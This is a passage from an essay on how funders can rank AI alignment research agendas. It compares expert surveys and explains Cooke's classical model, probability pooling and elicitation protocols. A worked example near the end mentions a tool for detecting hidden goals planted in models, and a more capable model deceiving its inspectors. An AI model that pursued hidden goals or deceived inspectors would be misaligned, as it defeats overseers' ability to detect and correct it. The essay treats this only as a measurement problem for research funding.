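The two-year limit in the tractability statement may explain part of this pattern, because it disadvantages slower research. A team can build and publish a new test for cyber abilities within months, while a team working on the theory of what goals training produces may have few results after two years even if its approach is right. Respondents could therefore rate evaluation higher without believing that it does more good in the long run.

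The importance statement measures how firmly people agree that the reduction in risk would be significant, not how large the reduction would be. Someone who thinks that solving one area would remove half of the risk and solving another would remove a twentieth could strongly agree in both cases. The definition of severe harm starts at 100 deaths, so preventing one industrial disaster and preventing human extinction can also get the same rating.

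Respondents had to assume that somebody solves the area's problems and puts the solutions to use. For evaluations this is a big assumption, since a perfect test for bioweapon abilities prevents nothing unless developers act on the result. Respondents who took "implementing the resulting solutions" to include such action would rate evaluations higher than those who did not. Neither statement addresses how likely the core challenges are to be solved or what harm the research might do. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities would also help people build more capable models, which could cancel out the safety benefit of the top-ranked area.

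One way to check the effect of wording is to compare a survey that asked different questions. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 125 alignment researchers rated how promising they found various research directions, without being given a budget or deadline. ("EA" is effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members the company surveyed separately.) The researchers rated evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, highest. They rated plans to have AI do the alignment research lower, and theoretical work lowest.

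Evaluation did well and theory did badly under both wordings, which suggests that many researchers really did hold this preference, but not that they were right. AE Studio suspects that people favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. The company has an interest in this explanation, since it pursues neglected approaches and expects most of them to fall into the unpopular theory group. But the respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They could rate evaluations as the most promising of the existing options and still think that none of them was enough.

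The researchers were also good at predicting how the community as a whole would rate each direction. This is useful to a funder because it means the ratings describe a settled opinion, but it also means a newcomer could produce the same ratings by repeating well-known common views. If ten experts formed their views from the same few conversations, the tenth adds very little evidence.

Survey results also depend on how finely the organisers divide a field. AE Studio's respondents rated interpretability highly as a broad group. O'Brien and colleagues asked about its parts separately. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the concepts and mechanisms inside a model, ranked 60th. Only seven or eight people rated each part, so the exact gap means little. Still, a funder who reads only AE Studio's survey might fund any interpretability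 project that applies, while one who reads O'Brien and colleagues' survey would first ask which kind it is.

### Experts rating their own field

O'Brien and colleagues started by recruiting first authors whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area, and encouraged respondents to rate only the areas they knew. This makes good use of expertise, because somebody who has worked on debate for years knows where progress has stalled. It also means that many of the people rating an area may have built their careers on it and may hope for some of the $10 million.

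The bias may not always raise ratings. Specialists can expect their own problems to take longer than outsiders do, and the people who rated debate and iterated amplification did not rate them highly for tractability. Responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own work. They suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their research areas.

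The ranking is hard to interpret if different groups of specialists use the scale differently, even if they all answer honestly. For example, cybersecurity experts might call a problem tractable when it needs one good engineering team, while theorists might call a problem tractable only when they can already see the proof. The cybersecurity areas would then rank higher just because their raters used a looser standard. Having everyone rate a few of the same areas would help an analyst detect this.

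The same selection weakens one of the survey's most optimistic findings, that all but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal for funders, but people usually choose a field because they think it is worth working on, so most respondents were likely to find something worth funding.

AE Studio had a larger sample, but recruited almost all of it through posts on two internet forums, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 18 per cent of the alignment researchers said they led or helped to lead an organisation. Only around 40 per cent had been involved in the field for two years or more, so an average over this group mostly reflects the views of newcomers. It may be better for measuring the mood of the community than for judging whether a ten-year programme will work.

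An agenda left off a survey's list gets no score, however good it is. AE Studio took its research directions from an earlier edition of the *Shallow Review*. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* tries to include early and unclear ideas, but admits that its editors "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody could already write a paper about. O'Brien's respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the survey's list of 105.

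### Separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness

The more recent *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) avoids some of these problems. It ranks projects for protecting AI systems from theft, attack and misuse, including attacks by the systems themselves. These projects overlap with alignment in a few places, such as controlling what AI agents may do, but the study's design is more relevant here than its results.

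The organisers first interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added ideas, and rated the resulting 68 projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each one. Gekker and colleagues combined the results as follows:

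cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The last term splits the value of a project equally among everyone working on it. If nine groups already work on it, a tenth group gets credit for 10% of the value. This is crude, because the ninth group may contribute nothing or may be the one that succeeds, and public sources miss secret and commercial work. But it does account for neglectedness, which a product of importance and tractability leaves out.

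The published lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities share only two entries. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranks first for importance, with 46.89 points, but has a cost-effectiveness of just 0.18. A public collection of security guides and training materials ranks first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, but has only 8.75 points for importance. The guides' scores make sense because they are cheap and easy to produce and would do a modest amount of good. A single combined ranking would have hidden this difference between importance and cost-effectiveness, which matters because a funder who can influence governments needs a different list from one who can hire two people.

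Gekker and colleagues also took more care over what the ratings mean. They converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions participants saw. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. This is easier to defend than dividing raw ratings by effort, but it gives anyone who rates an item 5 a large influence on the average. In a panel of 14, one person changing a rating from 4 to 5 raises the average by at least 6.4 points. That change would move formal verification of security properties from tenth place, with 35.2 points, to fifth or higher.

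The same panel considered the whole list, so differences in how generously specialist groups rate projects matter less than in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. But the 14 panelists had to rate projects ranging from cryptographic hardware to sanctions policy, and few can have known all of them well.

Gekker and colleagues also edited the ranking, merging three similar projects and filling the gap this left. The published cost-effectiveness list leaves out protocols for auditing AI companies, which had the second-highest score (1.74), because that project already appears on the importance list. The appendix explains this, but someone who reads only the summary would be misled about how cost-effective auditing was rated.

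Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI developers, and two of them founded it and hold shares. They disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. One of these, a specification for high-level security testing, ranks second on the published cost-effectiveness list. The research organisation RAND, which employs several of the other authors, arranged for independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured such interests. Workshop participants supplied the importance ratings, so the authors had more influence over the list of projects and its wording than over the numbers. The effect of wording in the other surveys suggests that this influence was still considerable.

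### Ranking risks instead of research

A funder might instead find out which risks are worst and then pay for research on those. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 risks using a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

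The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of rating their agreement with a statement. This lets an analyst see how much probability they gave to the worst cases. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 per cent chance. They put the chance at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, so a funder who cares mainly about human extinction can't tell how much of the 21.5 per cent is for extinction.

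The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, for misaligned AI and by about 10 points, to 12 per cent, for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating these falls as a measure of tractability, because larger risks have further to fall and some of the efforts may already be under way. They did not ask the experts which measures would work or what those measures would cost.

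Using a ranking of risks to rank research also requires judging how much research can reduce each risk. Concentration of power ranked fourth for severity, but Saeri and colleagues attribute much of this risk to market structure and unequal access to AI, which technical safeguards inside a model can't fix. Spending ten million dollars on alignment research might therefore do very little to reduce it.

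The study also allows a rare comparison between specialists and other experts. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, but they could choose their top three concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked high on both measures. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among the top concerns but only 20th for severity. Experts from other fields may have chosen this risk because it was familiar, or the severity scale may have missed something they cared about. A survey of research agendas could use the same design to identify areas that only their own specialists rate highly.

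### Consensus documents and newer polls

Some comparisons do not rank research. For the Singapore Consensus of 2025, Song and colleagues collected proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen other sets of research priorities. An eight-member committee wrote a draft, and more than 100 conference participants commented on it over several rounds. The final document groups research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after they are built. It includes only points that a wide range of researchers agreed on.

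This process suits a document that many countries and companies have to accept, but it removes the disagreements that a funder most needs to know about. Everyone can support research on both verification and monitoring while disagreeing sharply about which deserves the next $10 million. In a rating exercise, the document is probably most useful at the start, for checking that the list of options has no large gaps. It also identifies research that rival developers have reason to share, such as methods for verifying claims about AI systems. None of the surveys had a criterion for whether rivals have reason to share the research.

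In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh invited readers of an internet forum to answer questions on which people in the field had very different intuitions (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, 2026). A panel of 14 people whom they describe as alignment researchers, including the writer Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, had already answered the same questions. They planned to compare the two groups. Such polls do not rank agendas, but if the groups differ widely on a question, a funder will know that the answer depends on whom she asks.

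## How experts are tested and their probabilities pooled

An average of survey answers gives an expert who is usually right the same weight as one who is usually wrong. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts on questions with known answers, an idea that grew into Cooke's classical model. Analysts have since used the model in volcanology, public health, ecology and aeronautics, as Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* (2018).

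Each expert answers two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the analyst wants answered, such as how well an inspection tool will work in two years. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the experts do not know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. The analyst scores the experts on the calibration questions and uses the scores to weight their answers to the target questions.

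### Statistical accuracy

Experts answer each question with a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. For example, an expert asked what percentage a forthcoming model will score on a test of honesty might answer 40, 50 and 60. This means she sees a 5 per cent chance that the score will be below 40 and a 5 per cent chance that it will be above 60, and thinks it is equally likely to be above or below 50.

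These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, the true values should fall into the bins in roughly these proportions over many questions. On ten questions, about one true value should fall outside her 5-to-95 range. Bad luck could produce more, but Colson and Cooke put the chance of three or more at 7 per cent, and of five or more at 0.2 per cent.

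The classical model measures the mismatch across all four bins:

2N × I(s, p) = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell into bin k, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty bin adds nothing. The analyst uses a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom to find the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability, a p-value, is the expert's statistical accuracy, and higher is better.

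If 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true values fall in the respective bins, the mismatch is 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89, and the statistical accuracy is 0.83. The table compares this result with others on ten questions.

| True values in each bin | Mismatch | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.86 | 0.003 |
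| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

An expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 is badly overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside her ranges when only one should have. An expert with counts of 0, 0, 9 and 1 had only one value fall outside her ranges, but all ten were above her medians, so she consistently guessed too low.

Small differences in the score mean very little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two experts who gave the same 5th and 95th percentiles. One scored 0.83, the highest score possible on ten questions. The other gave four medians that exactly equalled the true values, but the method counts an exact match as falling below the median. Her four bins therefore held 1, 6, 2 and 1 of the true values, and she scored only 0.39. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated. They recommend at least 15 questions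 because the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts ten as a compromise that saves the experts time but is enough to detect only large differences between them.

### Informativeness

The expert with 0, 5, 5 and 0 gave ranges wide enough to catch everything, and still scored 0.55. A second score, informativeness, rewards experts for committing themselves. It compares an expert's distribution with a flat background distribution over the whole range of possible answers:

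informativeness = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Here rₖ is the share of the background range that bin k covers. For a percentage, the range is 0 to 100, so answers of 40, 50 and 60 create bins that cover 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of it. Their informativeness is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.1) = 1.15, compared with 0.55 for answers of 30, 50 and 70. This fits Cooke's rule of thumb that doubling the informativeness roughly halves the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

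A wide range can still score well if the expert puts much of her probability in a small part of it. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they place 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17.

Many quantities have no natural limits like 0 and 100. For these, the analyst usually takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. An expert's informativeness therefore depends on who else is on the panel, because one extreme answer widens this background interval and makes all the other experts look more informative.

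### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is her statistical accuracy multiplied by her average informativeness over the calibration questions, or zero if her statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose Ruth's bins hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers and Owen's hold 3, 2, 2 and 3. Their calibration scores are 0.83 and 0.0018. If Ruth's informativeness is 1 and Owen's is 2, the products are 0.83 and 0.0036, so Ruth gets 99.6 per cent of the weight. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, Ruth gets all the weight because Owen's score is too low.

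Although the two scores are multiplied, high informativeness rarely makes up for low statistical accuracy, because statistical accuracy often varies between experts by factors of thousands or more, while informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three. Cooke intended this, since a narrow range is no use if the true value often falls outside it.

The cut-off is there to encourage honesty, since with it experts maximise their expected score in the long run by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts may set it at 0.05 or 0.01, make it low enough to include everyone, or choose the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. Cooke reports that the last approach typically gives weight to only one or two experts.

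Colson and Cooke describe a study of what invasive species had cost the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use in 2006, before American government agencies had published the figures. Their statistical accuracy ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and two experts received all the weight. A funder may find it hard to explain to the other seven why they were invited. The other seven experts' answers still help to set the background range, and the analyst keeps a record of their reasoning.

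The weights are useful only if experts' performance on the calibration questions carries over to other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* by holding back some of the calibration questions. On those questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

### Finding calibration questions for alignment

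General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, would not help test alignment researchers. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on such questions, and that their scores don't predict how they do in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the experts' own field, with answers that will appear shortly after the experts reply. An alignment panel could estimate how the next models will score on published safety tests, or what a laboratory found in an experiment it has finished but not yet reported.

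The calibration questions should also take the same form as the target questions. The usual version of the classical model works with quantities, such as percentages or costs. Hanea and Nane note that the version for yes-or-no events needs many more calibration questions and that analysts rarely use it. "How many of 100 faults will the method find?" is therefore a better target question than "Will the method work?"

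Calibration questions may also share a cause. Suppose all ten questions are about how well next year's models will do on different tests, and a new training method then raises every score. An expert who made sensible estimates could end up with bins of 0, 0, 9 and 1 and a statistical accuracy of 0.003. The formula treats this as ten separate pieces of evidence against her, although a single surprise raised all the scores.

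Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. About 5 per cent of them should get a calibration score below 0.05 by chance. When the questions were strongly related, 14 per cent scored that low on ten questions and 68 per cent on 100. Adding questions made the problem worse because the formula counted each one as new evidence.

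Calleo's simplest correction replaces N with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If the ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, the mismatch for bins of 0, 0, 9 and 1 halves to 6.9, and the score rises from 0.003 to 0.07, which puts the expert above a cut-off of 0.05. But the correction relies on an estimate of how strongly the questions are related, and one set of true values can't fully separate a shared surprise from an expert's own bias. It is safer to mix questions whose answers are unlikely to move together, such as those about test scores, training costs and whether published results replicate.

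### Averaging probabilities

The simplest way to pool experts' answers is to average their probabilities, with equal or unequal weights. The classical model averages the experts' whole distributions in this way. If one expert gives an agenda a 10 per cent chance of success and another gives it 0.1 per cent, the equally weighted average is about 5 per cent. If the second expert had said 0.001 per cent, a hundred times lower, the average would hardly have changed.

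Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, gives more weight to very low probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the analyst converts the probabilities to odds and takes their geometric mean. Here the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 95, a probability of just over 1 per cent. The choice of rule changes the estimated value of the agenda about fivefold.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example where geometric pooling is clearly better than averaging. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and sees nothing, so she gives that bed a probability of 0.04 per cent and divides the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed only about 50 per cent, although between them the experts have almost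 ruled out the other two. The geometric pool gives it about 95 per cent.

Geometric pooling works here because both experts had good reasons for their low probabilities. If an expert gives a possibility 0.04 per cent out of overconfidence, her estimate lowers the pooled probability just as much, and if she gives it zero, the pooled probability is zero regardless of the other estimates. A panel that uses this rule should ask for the evidence behind every extreme answer.

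The two rules sometimes agree. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.99, both rules give 0.5, because odds of 1 to 99 and 99 to 1 cancel out. The rules give different results if 0.01 and 0.99 are densities, meaning the heights of the two experts' probability curves at one possible value of a quantity. The average is still 0.5, but the geometric mean is about 0.1 before the analyst rescales the curve so that its total probability is 1. Geometric pooling therefore favours values that both experts consider plausible.

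### Averaging quantiles

Analysts who have only three percentiles from each expert often average the 5th percentiles, the medians and the 95th percentiles separately. This method, called averaging quantiles, needs no assumptions about the rest of each distribution, but it can produce an answer that every expert rejects.

Suppose two experts estimate how many years it will take to make an inspection method work on the largest models. One is sure it will take 0 to 1 years, and the other is sure it will take 10 to 11. Each considers every time within her range equally likely. Averaging their probabilities puts half of the probability in each range and none between them, so the funder can see that the experts disagree. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6 years, which both experts consider impossible. Geometric pooling gives no answer because the two ranges don't overlap. It would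 give one if each expert left some probability outside her range, but the answer would depend on how much.

The quantile average is one year wide because each expert's range is one year wide. If the second expert had said 100 to 101 years, the average would run from 50 to 51. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. He also shows that its density at any percentile is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at that percentile. The harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number, so for densities of 0.01 and 0.99 it is only about 0.02.

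Some researchers defend averaging experts' quantiles rather than their probabilities. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the smaller variance. This can be an advantage because, as Yu, Taylor and Meng note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, averaging probabilities can produce a distribution that is too wide. If every expert's range is already wide enough, averaging probabilities when the ranges have different centres makes the result wider still.

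Cooke's data suggest that the opposite problem is more common. He found that the quantile average had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 28 of 49 studies, compared with 2 for an equally weighted average of probabilities. An alignment panel has a further reason to average probabilities, because a funder needs to know if one expert expects results next year and another expects them in ten years.

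The panel should also avoid asking only for best guesses and averaging them. Across 49 panels in *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), the average of the experts' medians missed the true value by an average factor of 1,472, while the median of their averaged distributions missed by a factor of 3.8. The first figure is so high because a few guesses were wrong by many orders of magnitude, and even one such guess can badly distort an average.

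### Extremizing

If several experts independently find evidence for the same conclusion, the group should be more confident than any one of them. Averaging can't produce that extra confidence, because the average of several identical probabilities is the same probability. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from the probability the experts started with.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses a coin of unknown bias to explain when to do this. Every bias is equally likely, so two experts who have seen no flips each give heads a probability of 1/2. Each then sees one flip land heads and raises her probability to 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the pooled probability should still be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 3/4, because the coin has landed heads twice.

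The general method works with odds. The analyst calculates how much the experts' evidence changed the odds on average, and raises that change to a power d:

pooled odds = starting odds × (average change in odds)ᵈ

The average here is a geometric mean, so d = 1 gives ordinary geometric pooling. If the experts' evidence is independent once the answer is known, d should equal the number of experts. Experts usually share some evidence, so the right value is lower. A value of 2 has worked well on real forecasts.

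According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), averaging is best when everyone has the same information, and the best rule becomes more like a vote as their information overlaps less. Forecasts from people with very different sources therefore need much more extremizing than forecasts from people who work closely together, as *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) also concludes.

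Alignment researchers read many of the same papers, and AE Studio found that they can predict one another's opinions well. Suppose ten of them each start from even odds and then give a project a 70 per cent chance of meeting its milestone. Pooling their judgments with d = 2 raises the probability to 84 per cent, but it should stay at 70 per cent if all ten relied on the same promising experiment.

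The effect of extremizing also depends on the starting probability. Suppose the experts' pooled probability is 30 per cent. If similar projects succeed 10 per cent of the time, the experts have found evidence in the project's favour, and extremizing with d = 2 raises the probability to 62 per cent. If the analyst instead starts from even odds, the same 30 per cent looks like evidence against the project, and extremizing lowers it to 16 per cent. Nobody has a reliable success rate for long-term alignment agendas, so a panel should extremize only near-term milestones for which it has a record of similar projects, and only when the experts have used different evidence.

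### Letting experts talk

An analyst can't learn why two experts disagree by applying a formula to their answers. The expert who said 0 to 1 years may have meant a laboratory demonstration, while the one who said 10 to 11 may have meant routine use by developers. They might agree completely once they know what the question means. Several procedures use discussion to uncover the reasons for disagreement, and are designed to keep the most senior or talkative person from deciding the answer.

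Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to rank AI risks. In a Delphi study, the experts usually don't meet. A facilitator passes their anonymous answers and reasons around the group for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers settle. If the answers still differ, the analyst can pool them mathematically.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert investigates the question and answers it privately, usually giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. The experts then see everyone's answers without names, and discuss the evidence and the question's wording with a facilitator. Afterwards each expert privately makes a final estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the group, and the analyst aggregates these estimates,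 often with equal weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this protocol to estimate risks from AI.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a group of experts agrees on a single probability distribution. The experts first make private judgments, for example by giving a median and quartiles or by placing chips on a grid to show where they think the answer lies. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's judgments and shows the curves to the group. The experts discuss their differences, then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert can therefore accept the group's distribution while keeping her own opinion.

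If discussion failed to resolve the disagreement between the two experts with ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 years, SHELF would produce one distribution covering both possibilities. IDEA would keep their final answers separate, so a funder could see more clearly who still disagrees. IDEA is therefore better for a dispute about how training works, while SHELF suits a funder who needs one distribution for a calculation and has a skilled facilitator.

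Agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the answer is right. Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts are also poor at judging whom to follow. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance on test questions. A facilitator can reduce this problem by collecting private estimates before anyone speaks. Calibration questions can also be added to any of the three procedures. Once the experts have shared their evidence, the analyst has much less reason to extremize their answers.

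### Turning a rating into a question

Agenda A scored 3 out of 10 for inner alignment. If a panelist objected that "agenda A is promising for inner alignment", no later event could show that either the score or the objection was wrong. Murray and colleagues make the same point about predictions that use words like "significantly". They prefer claims such as a tenfold rise in damage, which people can check against what happens.

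The panel first has to ask what the panelist expects to see if she is right. Suppose agenda A has an early tool for detecting hidden goals, and she thinks that a grant would make it reliable. The panel could then ask:

> Suppose the fund chooses among its finalists by lottery, and agenda A wins £1 million, paid in March 2027. On 31 December 2028, independent testers run the latest version of its tool on 200 models that the team has never seen. The testers have trained 100 of these models to pursue a hidden goal. If the tool is set to flag no more than 5 of the other 100, how many of the 100 with hidden goals will it flag?

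Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, then answers again assuming that agenda A loses the lottery and other funders act as usual. The panel agrees in advance that the tool would be good enough to use if it flagged more than 80 of the 100 models.

Suppose the panelist answers 30, 60 and 90 with the grant, and 20, 45 and 80 without it. The classical model spreads her probability evenly within each bin. With the grant, a third of the bin between 60 and 90 lies above the threshold of 80, so her chance of passing it is 0.45/3 + 0.05 = 0.20. Without the grant, it is 0.05. By her estimates, £1 million would raise the chance of a usable tool by 15 percentage points. A funder can compare that increase with what the same money would do elsewhere.

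The question includes a lottery so that experts estimate only the effect of the money. If they were asked simply to suppose that the fund supports agenda A, an expert might assume that reviewers had found the proposal unusually strong, and raise her estimate for that reason. A real lottery would also help the fund check the answers. Agenda A can only win or lose, so one of each expert's two answers will never be tested. But if the fund held lotteries among many similar finalists, it could compare the difference in average results between winners and losers with the differences the experts predicted.

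The test covers goals that people have planted in today's models. The panel should ask separately for the probability that the tool would also catch a more capable model that was trying to deceive its inspectors.

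## Whether weighting experts by test results improves the answer

Weighting experts by performance takes time, since somebody has to find calibration questions and the experts have to answer them. This is worthwhile only if it improves the answers to the target questions. Analysts can rarely check this directly, because they consult experts about quantities that nobody can measure yet. Researchers have instead tested the weights on calibration questions, and the results depend on whether they used the same questions to set the weights.

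### Using the same questions twice

An analyst compares two sets of weights by scoring each pooled distribution as if it were another expert. The combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. In 2008 Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 studies that had used the classical model, and found that performance weights scored better than equal weights. Colson and Cooke repeated the comparison on 33 later studies. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of them, and their combined score was on average about 3.4 times that of equal weights.

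Both comparisons are biased towards performance weights because they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. An expert who gets lucky on ten questions receives a large weight, and her luck counts again when the analyst scores the pool on those ten questions. The analyst usually also chooses the cut-off that gives the best score on them. When the cut-off was not chosen this way, the performance-weighted pool had lower statistical accuracy than the equally weighted pool in about 30 per cent of the 33 studies.

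### Holding questions back

The decision analyst Robert Clemen tried a fairer test in 2008. For each question, he recalculated the weights from the other questions and used them to predict that question's answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would happen by chance about 21 per cent of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found none when they extended the analysis to 40 studies a year later.

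Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst holds back one of the tails, the first expert looks better on the other nine tosses. If weights are proportional to the probability each expert gave those nine results, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of tails is only 0.32. The same happens whichever toss the analyst holds back, so the pooled probability of the missing result is 0.32 all ten times.

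Holding back more questions at once weakens this bias but doesn't remove it. If the analyst holds back two of the ten tosses at a time, the pool's typical probability for the missing results rises from 0.32 to 0.36, which is still well below 0.5.

Later researchers therefore split the questions into a larger set that determines the weights and a smaller one that tests them. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better overall in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions. With ten questions, this leaves two for testing, which can be chosen in 45 ways. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions.

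| Test | Questions held back | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | one at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 20 per cent | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20 per cent | 42 of 49 studies |

The four rows overlap, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. For example, the 49 studies include the earlier 33. If the results for those 33 did not change, performance weights won in all 16 studies added since.

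The choice of split also affects the count. Among the 33 studies, performance weights won in 19 when 20 per cent of the questions were used to set the weights, 22 when half were, and 26 when 70 or 80 per cent were. Colson and Cooke had good reasons for choosing 80 per cent, since weights based on most of the questions are more stable and closer to those the original study would have used, but no other split they tried gave a higher count.

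### Narrower ranges at some cost in accuracy

Performance weights had slightly lower statistical accuracy than equal weights on the held-back questions, averaging 0.43 across the 49 studies compared with 0.54. Neither figure is poor, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

The scores behind these averages are noisy, because a test on two questions is very crude. If both true values fall inside the pool's 5th-to-95th percentile range, the pool scores 0.94 when they lie on opposite sides of its median and 0.36 when they lie on the same side. Averaging over many splits helps, but each study still has only about ten questions.

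The gain was in informativeness, which roughly doubled in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when at least half of the test questions were used to set the weights. This is equivalent to ranges about half as wide. If statistical accuracy also fell by a fifth, the combined score would rise by about 60 per cent, close to the average advantage of 63 per cent that Cooke and colleagues found. A funder choosing between two agendas with overlapping ranges may think the narrower ranges are worth the lower accuracy. If she mainly wants to avoid surprises, she may reasonably prefer equal weights.

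Performance weighting helps less when only a single best estimate is needed. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one on all the calibration questions, without holding any back. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of their performance-weighted ones. Performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12 per cent compared with equal weights. A panel gets most of the improvement over averaging medians by asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, which requires no calibration questions.

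### Finding one very good expert

The advantage of performance weighting depends mostly on how well calibrated the best expert is. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the performance-weighted pool scored 2.1 times as high as the equally weighted one on held-back questions. Otherwise it scored only 1.2 times as high. Colson and Cooke found no clear relation between the size of the advantage and the number of experts or calibration questions.

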